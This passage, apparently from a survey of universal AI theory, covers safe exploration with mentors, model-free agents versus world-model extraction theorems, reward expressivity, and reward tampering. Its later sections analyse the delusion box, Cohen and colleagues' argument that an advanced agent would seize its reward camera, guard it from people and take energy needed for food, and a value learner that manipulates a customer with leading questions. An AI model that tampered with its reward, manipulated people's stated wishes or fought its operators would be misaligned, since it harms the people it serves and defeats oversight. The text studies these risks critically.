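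The theorem doesn't give a time by which the disaster must happen, and it applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. An agent that ruled out sudden paradises, or accepted that it might miss one, could stop experimenting. AIXI does the latter, since it gives those environments positive weight but may decide that exploring them isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable, given their result. AIXI's willingness to stop exploring, which keeps it from being asymptotically optimal, may therefore be an advantage in a world with traps.

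### Borrowing someone else's experience

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming an *ergodic* environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues object that a method developed under this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false, because the assumption rules out catastrophes.

Mentee is a proposed agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs. It keeps one set of probabilities for the environment and another for the mentor's policy, and is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more. If its horizon is bounded, the probability of handing over goes to zero, and in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

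The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but if it is mediocre, the theorem guarantees Mentee only mediocre performance. The theorem also requires the mentor's policy to be among those Mentee considers. Safety during exploration depends on the mentor avoiding disasters. Even if it does, Mentee could enter a trap when acting on its own beliefs, because it may generalise badly from what it has seen.

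In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. Because the other agents had no access to the mentor's knowledge, the comparison shows how useful that knowledge was, but not that Mentee's design is better in other respects.

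*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a stronger type of guarantee, a bound on regret, for a narrower class of environments. The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a subroutine that sometimes delegates an action to an advisor. The bound holds even if there are traps and the agent can't start over. Regret counts losses from the beginning, so an agent can't satisfy the bound by falling into a trap and then acting as well as possible from there. The proof covers only Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

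As Cohen and colleagues describe Kosoy's approach, the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the advisor do so, and the advisor must always have some chance of choosing the best action. Mentee's mentor doesn't have to meet that condition, but in return Mentee has no guarantee of doing better than its mentor. Kosoy's method also relies on returning to states where the agent has already watched the advisor, but in a general environment the whole history matters, and no history occurs twice.

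A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less with a successful agent. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, and they might not recognise one if an agent began it. Copying a person's habits can protect an agent even from dangers the person couldn't identify.

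### Whether exploration is a separate component

As in the game with actions A and B, a planning agent explores when its prior makes exploring worthwhile. Suppose the door has a keyhole, and looking through it means giving up one step's reward but reveals the reward on the other side. The agent can then go through the door if that reward is 1 and stay otherwise, which raises its expected reward per step from 0.6 to 0.64. With at least 17 steps left, a Bayes-optimal agent looks first, provided that the view through the keyhole is evidence about the other side under its prior. Under a dogmatic prior in which looking is expected to bring punishment, the same agent would never look.

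In some classes of environments, an agent explores enough through planning alone. Leike and Hutter point out that in ergodic Markov decision processes, a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows without limit. The agent can recover from its mistakes in these environments, and as its horizon grows, the long-term gain from almost any useful experiment eventually exceeds the reward lost by trying it.

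A Bayesian agent therefore explores as a result of planning, and its prior and horizon determine how much. It needs an additional exploration rule only if it must eventually act well in every computable environment, whatever its prior. Where some mistakes are permanent, pursuing that guarantee seems unwise, because the agent has to take risks it judges not worth taking. Information about dangers the agent can't safely test has to come from another source, such as a prior that suits the world or a mentor who already knows where the traps are.

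## Whether the agent must contain a world model

Exploring safely, like planning, seems to require predicting what an action will do before taking it. AIXI does this with a *world model*, a representation of how the environment responds to each action. Its world model is a mixture over environments, which it uses to search for the best action. But an agent could instead learn to predict only how much reward tends to follow each action. Such *model-free* agents are common in practical reinforcement learning.

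Two recent results seem to conflict over what a model-free agent can achieve. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and concluded that there is no model-free path to general agents. Kim and Lee (2026) proved that a model-free agent can eventually come within any chosen margin of the best possible performance in a very wide class of environments.

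### A universal agent that predicts only returns

Kim and Lee call their agent AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction. AIXI applies universal induction to environments, whereas AIQI applies it to *returns*. The return at step $t$ is the discounted reward from that step onwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}.$$

AIQI cuts the sum off after $H$ steps and rounds it down to one of $M$ evenly spaced values. For example, with $\gamma = 0.5$, $H = 3$ and $M = 10$, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 0.625, which AIQI records as 0.6.

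Before each step, AIQI assigns a probability $\psi(z \mid h, a)$ to every possible return $z$, given the history $h$ and each action $a$ it could take. It then averages:

$$\hat{Q}(h,a) = \sum_z z\; \psi(z \mid h, a).$$

The agent takes the action with the highest average predicted return, but on a small fraction $\tau$ of steps it acts at random. It uses past observations to predict returns, but never predicts the next observation or simulates a future.

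At step 10, the agent can't yet know the return for step 9, because that return depends on rewards still to come. AIQI therefore rotates through $N$ separate predictors, with $N$ at least as large as $H$. With $H = N = 3$, the predictor used at step 10 has learned from the returns for steps 7, 4 and 1. The return for step 7 depends only on the rewards at steps 7, 8 and 9, which the agent has already received. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture over possible rules for predicting returns, just as AIXI's model is a mixture over environments.

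A return depends on the agent's later actions as well as on the environment, so AIQI is in effect predicting how well its own future behaviour will turn out. As with Self-AIXI, choosing the action with the highest predicted return gradually improves that behaviour. The random actions keep large errors about actions it rarely chooses from lasting forever.

The main theorem is that AIQI is strongly asymptotically optimal up to a chosen error $\varepsilon$, so the gap between its value and the best achievable value eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$, though the theorem doesn't give a time by which this must happen. The proof shows that the return predictions become accurate, so each action is nearly the best one given how AIQI will behave afterwards. It then shows that the total gap can't exceed the discounted sum of the small losses from each action, plus a remainder that discounting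 makes negligible. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorem's conditions allow a random action on one step in 1,000, with 1,000 possible returns, a cut-off at 66 steps and 104 predictors.

AIQI replaces the world model with the assumption that the true rule for its returns is among the rules its predictors consider, which is a form of the grain of truth condition. This condition is circular in the same way as Self-AIXI's, whereas AIXI avoids the circularity because its hypotheses are only about the environment. Kim and Lee also satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, so AIQI is no more computable than AIXI.

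The random actions also expose AIQI to traps. In the earlier door example, if AIQI acts at random on one step in 1,000, it has a 99 per cent chance of leaving within 10,000 steps, even if it correctly predicts that the other side is worse.

### What AIQI cannot learn from someone else's record

AIQI's guarantee covers only experience that it generates itself. Kim and Lee use a simple repeated game to prove that AIQI can fail when it learns from another policy's behaviour. In a version with two steps per round, playing action 1 twice gives a reward of 1, playing action 1 and then anything else gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.3. AIQI learns from the record of a player who, after starting with action 1, repeats it only 15 per cent of the time.

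In this record, the average reward is 0.15 for rounds that start with action 1 and 0.3 for rounds that start with anything else. AIQI learns both averages correctly, so it avoids action 1 except when it picks it at random, and gets about 0.3 per round instead of 1. The record contains enough information to do better, because every round in which the player chose action 1 twice gave a reward of 1. An agent that had learned the rules of the game from the same record could work out this plan, even though the player rarely followed it. Hutter's result on self-optimising policies guarantees that AIXI eventually does this whenever any policy can.

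A world model lets an agent reuse experience for behaviour very different from the behaviour that produced it. AIQI's predictions mix facts about the environment with facts about whoever was acting, and AIQI can't separate the two.

Kim and Lee also compared computable versions of AIQI and AIXI on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. Both used context tree weighting, the same fast predictor as in the Self-AIXI experiment. AIQI did better for a given amount of computing time in all three tasks because it didn't have to simulate futures, while the AIXI version ran 200 simulations per step, or 40 on the grid. But AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and the AIXI version for 10,000, so the advantage in computing time doesn't show that AIQI learns from less experience.

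### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues make assumptions about what an agent can do rather than how it works. Their agent receives a goal and acts to achieve it in a *controlled Markov process*, an environment in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The environment has finitely many states and its probabilities never change. The agent sees the state exactly and can get from any state to any other. A basic goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, whose *depth* is the number of sub-goals in it. They can also be combined as alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer.

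An agent has failure rate $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With $\delta = 0.5$, it succeeds at least half as often as an ideal agent. The theorem requires the agent to be deterministic but assumes nothing else about its design or training.

Suppose we want to find the probability $p$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

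- take action $a$ first, then try the transition $N$ times and have it succeed at most $k$ times;
- take a different action $b$ first, then try the transition $N$ times and have it succeed more than $k$ times.

The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. The agent can always return to $s$ for a new attempt, because every state is reachable and there is no time limit, so only $p$ determines which alternative has the better chance. We repeat the question for different values of $k$ and note where the agent's answer changes.

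With $p = 0.3$ and ten attempts, the chance of at most two successes is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent. An ideal agent therefore bets on "more than $k$" for $k = 2$ and on "at most $k$" for $k = 3$. The switch at 3 gives an estimate of 3/10 for $p$. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse bet as long as that bet's chance of winning is at least half that of the better one. It could switch only at 2, 3 or 4, so its choices still put $p$ between about 0.2 and 0.4.

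In general, if the agent has failure rate $\delta$ on goals of depth up to $n$, its choices determine an estimate $\hat{p}$ with

$$|\hat{p} - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A goal with fifty attempts has depth 101, because the opening action counts as one sub-goal and each attempt adds two. For $p = 0.5$ at this depth, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent with failure rate 0 and 0.1 for one with failure rate 0.5. At depth 1,001, the error is at most about 0.07 even for an agent with failure rate 0.9. We can reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's choices by repeating the procedure for each transition.

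The theorem requires much less of the agent for rare events. If $p = 0.001$, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. An agent could treat such a transition as impossible and still meet the standard, which can matter a great deal if the rare event is a disaster.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the argument fails completely for one-step goals. To be optimal, an agent that only has to reach some set of states at the next step needs to know which action is best for each set, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so nothing about them can be inferred from the agent's choices.

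This also explains a weakness in the *good regulator theorem*, an older result from cybernetics. As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller must be deterministic. It is often summarised as saying that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but a controller that always takes the same action is deterministic and need not contain any useful information about the system.

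### When the agent breaks the assumptions

The theorem guarantees nothing about agents that fail some goals completely. Real agents are rarely competent at every goal in a large family, so Richens and colleagues tested the idea on agents with such failures. They trained the agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' answers to a simpler set of questions than the one in the proof. The table gives the average error over all transitions, with ten agents for each amount of training.

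| Maximum depth setting | 500 training steps | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

The method worked well on average even though every agent failed completely on some goals. Beyond a depth of about 100, deeper questions hardly helped, probably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned. However, the agents were model-based. Each learned explicit transition probabilities and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract an existing model, but not that model-free training would produce one.

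Later work relaxes several of the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomise their choices, provided that their failure rate is below one half. An agent can reach a failure rate of one half without knowing anything, because tossing a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success. For $p = 0.5$ and fifty attempts, the error bound for such agents is about 0.11 at failure rate 0 and 0.18 at failure rate 0.4. Randomising therefore hides some of what the agent knows, but a competent agent must still learn how the environment works.

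Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. For example, we can ask a deterministic agent to choose between one success and a run of $m$ failures. If $p = 0.1$, the run of failures is more likely than the success only up to $m = 21$, so an ideal agent switches to the success at $m = 22$. We can infer $p$ to within a narrow range from where the agent switches.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over the bets. Suppose one bet succeeds with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. An agent that loses only 5 per cent of the best achievable chance of success can choose the worse bet at most 7.5 per cent of the time, so its choices still carry information even if it randomises. But longer goals do not remove all the error here, because an agent can have a low average loss while being badly wrong about a few transitions.

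*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this unevenness is normal. It proves that a suboptimal deterministic agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone can't keep its failure rate under any fixed bound below 1 at all depths. Small losses can compound. An agent that is 99 per cent as good as possible at each of 69 independent steps completes the whole series less than half as often as an ideal agent. This is consistent with the extraction theorem, which applies up to a particular depth, but it makes it unrealistic to assume that an agent is competent at every long goal.

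Lu and colleagues therefore assess each transition separately, using only goals that depend on it. A shopping agent might know well what happens when it submits a checkout form but know little about the rest of the site. If the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals with $n = 50$, their bound for a transition with $p = 0.5$ is about 0.04. But their algorithm requires the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a transition but can't discover an unknown one.

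### What hidden states change

Many environments show the agent only part of their state. Cifuentes proves that the extraction theorem for randomising agents still holds there, even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals refer to the hidden states. After the first action, moving at random is an optimal strategy, because with no time limit it will eventually produce all the attempts. The agent never has to know whether it succeeded, but it has to know $p$ to choose the better bet at the start. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the goals had to be achieved quickly.

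The conclusion changes if the goals refer only to observations. A blind agent always sees the same thing, so it can be optimal without any knowledge of the hidden world. Nayebi studies predictions about observations and finds that competence doesn't generally determine the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. But a competent agent does have to remember distinctions that matter for the predictions. Suppose a light at the start of a maze shows whether the exit is on the left or the right, and the junction looks the same in both cases. An agent that must bet on where the exit is has to remember what the light showed, but it doesn't have to if no task depends on the light.

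### Why the two results are compatible

Part of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the term "world model". In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) observes that people use it for predictors of an environment's dynamics, learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. Kim and Lee mean an explicit component that predicts what the environment will do. AIQI lacks one, so an agent can be very general without it. Richens and colleagues mean information that someone could recover from the agent's policy. They say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

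The extraction theorem is still stronger than the claim that we can describe the agent *as if* it had beliefs. Classical theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, let us assign beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways, but those beliefs may be completely false. The transition probabilities in the extraction theorem are the true ones, up to the stated error.

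The two results also require different things of the agent. AIQI has a single reward signal and needs to predict only what affects its return. If pressing a button turns a lamp red or green and the colour never affects any reward, AIQI can be optimal without learning how often each colour appears. An agent that might be asked to make the lamp turn red more than thirty times in fifty attempts can't ignore the colour. The extraction procedure depends on giving one agent many such tasks, so it can't recover the probability of red from an agent whose single fixed reward doesn't depend on the lamp.

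The gap narrows if AIQI's reward depends on many goals. Suppose someone puts AIQI in a finite environment, keeps presenting it with either-or goals, and rewards it for achieving them. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough compared with the rewards at stake, AIQI must eventually choose the better option whenever one is clearly better. Its choices would then reveal the transition probabilities, although it would still have no component that predicts the next state. The two theorems together strongly suggest this, but neither paper proves it, and discounting and AIQI's random actions would complicate a proof.

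The extraction theorem also assumes a different kind of environment from the general ones that AIQI can handle. The extraction procedure needs many attempts at the same transition, from the same state and with the same probability each time. In a general environment, the next percept may depend on the whole history, so the same situation may never occur twice. Some general environments also contain transitions that can't be undone, which the theorem excludes by assuming that every state is reachable from every other. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent in a general environment must contain a world model, even in the sense of recoverable information.

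### Brooks and the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) against building explicit models into machines. Richens and colleagues summarise the view as holding that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that repeatedly perceive and act, without learning explicit representations. They think the success of model-free agents across many tasks largely supports this view, but they cite evidence that such agents may learn implicit models.

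AIQI supports Brooks's narrower claim that a general agent needs no separate, explicit model. But AIQI uses its whole history and maintains elaborate predictions, rather than reacting only to what it currently perceives. The extraction theorem is evidence against the stronger claim that an agent can be flexible without acquiring information about how its environment works. In finite, stationary environments, an agent that can pursue many long goals has that information, whether or not any part of it looks like a model.

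The theorem is strong largely because it requires the agent to choose its bet before it can test the transition. If the agent could try the transition a few hundred times first, it could start with no knowledge of $p$ and learn enough from those trials. An agent in Brooks's style can do well wherever checking is easy and mistakes are reversible. Where failure is fatal or there is only one chance, the agent must already have the relevant knowledge. Richens and colleagues suggest that this need could explain how animals came to have world models, and they accept that some learning during the task is unavoidable where accurate models are unattainable.

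### Adapting to changed conditions

An agent may also have to cope with changes in its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that this requires knowing what causes what. Suppose a program diagnoses a disease by checking whether a patient has a fever. In its records, 60 per cent of patients have the disease, but only 9 per cent of those without a fever do. The program can diagnose well from these figures without knowing whether the disease causes the fever or the reverse.

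Then a new drug removes the fever from every patient. If the disease causes the fever, 60 per cent of patients still have the disease, and the best guess for each is "ill". If the fever causes the disease, only 9 per cent now have it, and the best guess is "healthy". The original records are the same in both cases, so a program that still diagnoses well after the change must have some information about the direction of causation, and we can infer that direction from its answers.

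The proof extracts this information much as the either-or goals do. It considers mixtures of changes and finds where the best decision switches. Suppose the disease causes the fever, the drug is in use, and a separate treatment cures a random share of patients. The best guess switches from "ill" to "healthy" when that share passes one sixth, because five sixths of 60 per cent is 50 per cent, so the switching point reveals the original rate of 60 per cent. Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, optimal decisions under all such mixtures determine the whole causal model of the variables that matter to the outcome. Decisions with a small loss determine an approximate causal model, and an approximate causal model is enough to keep the loss small.

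The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, so it excludes Markov decision processes, in which the agent's actions change the state. It also assumes the agent decides well under a very large set of changes. A program that handles only a few familiar changes may need much less causal knowledge.

If each state records both fever and disease, an agent in a fixed environment can plan for any goal using the probabilities of moving from one combined state to the next. Richens and colleagues point out that those probabilities generally don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

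If the agent's actions count as interventions, transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge, because they give the effects of those actions. Nayebi shows that they still don't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients. The same patients might recover under either treatment, or each patient might recover under exactly one. The probabilities are identical in both cases, so an agent could be optimal at every goal used to extract them and still not know whether a patient who wasn't cured by one treatment would have been cured by the other.

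## Specifying what the agent should pursue

Knowing exactly how many patients each treatment cures does not give an agent a reason to want patients cured. Suppose one treatment cures 70 per cent of patients and another cures 30 per cent. An agent that assigns utility 1 to a cure and 0 to continued illness picks the first treatment, while an agent with the same beliefs and the opposite utilities picks the second. Both agents predict equally well, so we cannot distinguish them by their predictive accuracy.

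In general, an agent that maximises expected utility picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\, u(h),$$

where $h$ ranges over the possible histories. Replacing $u$ with $1-u$ leaves every probability unchanged but turns the best action into the worst. More data wouldn't bring the two agents together, because data only affect $P$. Before they know which treatment works better, both agents may even want to run the same trial, and they part ways once they have the result.

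AIXI gets its goal from the reward in each percept, and it learns what brings reward the same way it learns everything else. But someone still has to turn what they want into numbers, and those numbers have to keep matching what that person wants, even when the agent can influence the numbers.

### Which goals a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. The standard kind of reward is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some sets of policies a designer might consider acceptable, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

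In a simple case of this kind, an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. The designer wants it to press a different button in each room and doesn't mind which. Let $V_{12}$ be the value of pressing 1 in the first room and 2 in the second. What the agent earns in one room doesn't depend on what it presses in the other, so

$$V_{11} + V_{22} = V_{12} + V_{21}.$$

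If $V_{12}$ and $V_{21}$ are both as high as possible, then $V_{11}$ and $V_{22}$ must be too, so pressing the same button everywhere is also optimal under this reward. Similarly, no Markov reward can make a robot on a grid keep moving in one direction while leaving the choice of direction open.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting, and in nearly every setting found some that no reward could express. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is awkward for the designer of a general agent, who doesn't know which environment the agent will face.

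The two-room problem disappears if the reward can depend on the past, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 each time the agent switches buttons. Rewards in AIXI's environments can already depend on the whole history, so this kind of example is a problem for ordinary reinforcement learning but not for AIXI.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. Four of their conditions come from the classical theory of expected utility by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

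- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Any goal that meets these conditions has a utility function, and the reward for each step can simply be the change in utility that the step brings. Computing that change may require remembering the whole history, however. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. In terms of the utility $u$, it amounts to

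$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

where $t$ is an opening step, $h$ is the history that follows it, and the discount $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. Adding the same opening to two histories can shrink the difference between their utilities but never reverse it. The two-room goal breaks this condition, because pressing button 1 first makes 2 the better continuation, and pressing 2 first makes 1 better.

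A goal with a hard limit can break the independence condition, and giving the agent a longer memory doesn't fix this. Suppose a taxi's owner wants the highest expected fares with at most a 1 per cent risk of an accident per day. Plan A earns 50 with no risk and plan B earns 100 with a 2 per cent risk, so the owner must choose A. If a coin flip decides each morning whether the taxi goes out, plan A earns 25 on average and plan B earns 50 with a 1 per cent risk. Plan B is now within the limit, so the owner prefers it. A fixed penalty for accidents can't reproduce this reversal, because the coin flip halves both the expected fares and the expected penalty, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

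Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting incomparable values, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that might be incomparable. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, concludes from impossibility theorems in ethics that a general AI should not have a utility function. A milder response is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the two-room example, one reward could count presses of button 1 and another presses of button 2, with a minimum for each.

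Anyone who thinks rationality requires the five conditions will call the goals in these examples defective. The taxi's owner might reasonably disagree. The theorem shows that their disagreement is about the five conditions, but it can't show who is right.

David Silver and colleagues proposed the bolder *reward-is-enough* hypothesis in 2021, which holds that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a scalar reward is not enough and argued for several explicit objectives. Even if one number can express every goal, Silver's hypothesis also requires that maximising that number will produce the abilities. An agent can maximise expected reward and still lack an ability that would earn it more, as AIXI's inability to predict its own malfunctions shows.

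### Agents that can change their own input

A reward can express the designer's goal perfectly and still lead the agent away from that goal if the agent can change the reward signal. Ring and Orseau studied this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using an imaginary device called the *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show anything, including a reward of 1 at every step.

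Let $p$ be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would otherwise receive the maximum reward whenever there is no box. A reward maximiser will therefore use the box at the latest when

$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

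With $\bar r = 0.6$, that is a probability of about 0.71. The agent is working as specified, since its utility function depends on the number it receives and the box raises that number. *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would take control of its reward channel.

Replacing the reward with another goal doesn't necessarily help. Ring and Orseau consider an agent whose goal is defined by its observations and whose utility halves with every step it takes to reach that goal. If reaching the goal takes ten steps in the world, but the box can display the right observations in three, the agent will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1/128 to having such a box. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly will make the box produce an easily predictable sequence. Predicting well is therefore a harmless objective only as long as the predictor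 can't influence its inputs.

The exception is Orseau's *knowledge-seeking agent*. Its utility, measured at some distant future step, is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the probability that its prior gave to its history $h$. A history with a low prior probability has ruled out most of the hypotheses. With eight equally likely hypotheses, an experiment that identifies the right one leaves a history with a probability of 1/8. Ring and Orseau argue informally that an optimal agent of this type would not keep using the box, because output that the agent wrote itself contains no further information about the world. They only expect the learning version to behave the same way.

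A knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to explore, which AIXI can lose. But it doesn't distinguish useful information from useless information. Any particular sequence of twenty fair coin flips has a probability of about one in a million, so by this measure, watching the flips is worth more than finding out which of eight medicines works. The agent also has no preference about what happens to the patients.

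### Why a reward is ambiguous

The delusion box shows that a reward maximiser would tamper if it knew how. Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would learn how from ordinary experience. The Decoder describes an agent that reads its reward through a camera pointed at a number. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the display or the number that reaches the camera. Both explanations fit all the data until something comes between the display and the camera. Even a perfect predictor can't tell them apart without a test, such as holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

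The test is an exploration problem like the game with actions A and B. The agent loses one step's reward if the test fails, but receives a reward of 1 from then on if it succeeds. An agent with a long enough horizon will therefore run the test even if it finds the camera explanation unlikely.

If the card works, the agent has a reason to protect the camera from anything that might interfere with it, including people. It can always use more energy to reduce the remaining risk. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

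The argument has six premises, and one can question each of them.

| Premise | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward | It may pursue whatever earned reward in training and never consider the reward itself |
| It plans under uncertainty and weighs the costs and benefits of learning | It may care only about its next reward, or closely imitate people |
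| It has no strong initial bias towards the explanation its designers intended | Its designers may be able to build in such a bias |
| Testing the explanations costs little | Its operators may notice the test and shut it down |
| Gaining enough power to secure the reward is possible | The actions available to it may be too limited |
| A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest | People may prevent the contest or stop the agent early |

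The first four premises imply that the agent will tamper, and the last two imply that its tampering will be catastrophic. The third premise is hard to assess under the universal prior, because neither explanation clearly has a shorter program and a suitable reference machine could favour either. A prior can also stop the agent from running the test at all, as the dogmatic priors did, but nobody has a general method for making a prior stop only the tests the designers dislike.

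The first premise has caused the most argument. Critics say that reward only shapes an agent's behaviour during training, so an agent rewarded for winning at chess might end up wanting to win at chess and have no interest in the reward itself. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it must treat reward as evidence of success, find out what causes it, and then do that. Cohen argues that an agent that has learned this strategy would consider using it in other settings and find that it works there too.

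This reply makes a good case that a very general reward learner must be *able* to pursue reward deliberately. It is less convincing about what the agent will pursue when it has a choice, because an agent can use a score to learn the rules of a game without wanting a high score for its own sake. The critics also point out that people don't devote themselves to maximising dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Cohen answers that people have innate drives as well as learned ones, so they aren't pure reinforcement learners. AIXI maximises reward by definition, so this uncertainty doesn't apply to it, but what a trained system comes to want is an empirical question.

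Cohen's essay assigns deliberately optimistic odds to the premises. It gives a 10 per cent chance that at least one premise fails for every dangerously advanced agent that people build without trying to avoid the problem. After allowing for laws and other ways of stopping such agents, it puts the risk of catastrophe at 39 per cent or more. These odds are personal judgements, and the final figure depends as much on politics as on the theory of reward.

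### Learning what people want

If reward is an unreliable stand-in for what people want, an agent could treat what they want as unknown and try to learn it. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a rule of this kind that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. The agent has a probability distribution over utility functions $U$ and updates it on its history. It picks the action with the highest value of

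$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

Each possible future is therefore judged by the utility functions that would be probable if that future came about.

Suppose a drone is delivering a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to want it at home or at work. Delivery to the right place is worth 1 at home and 0.8 at work, where the drone arrives later. Delivery to the wrong place is worth 0. Guessing home has an expected value of 0.5, while asking and getting a truthful answer has an expected value of 0.9, so the drone has a reason to find out what the customer wants.

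But suppose the drone can also ask a leading question that always gets the answer "home", and its rule for $P(U \mid h)$ takes answers at face value. The leading question is then worth 1, because the drone expects to end up with the utility function that is easier to satisfy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) shows when some kinds of agents have this problem and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

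The drone has no such incentive if it treats the customer's wish as a fact that its question can't change. An answer it would have received whatever the customer wanted is then no evidence of that wish, so the leading question is worth only 0.5, while the honest one is still worth 0.9. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* calls this kind of learning process *uninfluenceable* and notes that it resembles Bayesian updating and can't be manipulated.

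The designers of a value learner still have to specify how evidence relates to people's wishes. If people say one thing and do another, the data alone don't determine which to believe. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, warns that a machine will act as programmed, and that a formal specification may match human intentions poorly. With a value learner, the designers risk misspecifying what counts as evidence for the goal, rather than the goal itself. This is probably an improvement, since the learner can correct some of its mistakes, but it can't use its rule for interpreting evidence to discover that the rule is wrong.

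$U(h)$ can also reintroduce the delusion box problem. If the utility of a delivery depends only on what the drone sees, a picture of a satisfied customer yields as much utility as a real satisfied customer, so the utility function has to refer to the actual customer.

### Goals under changing world models

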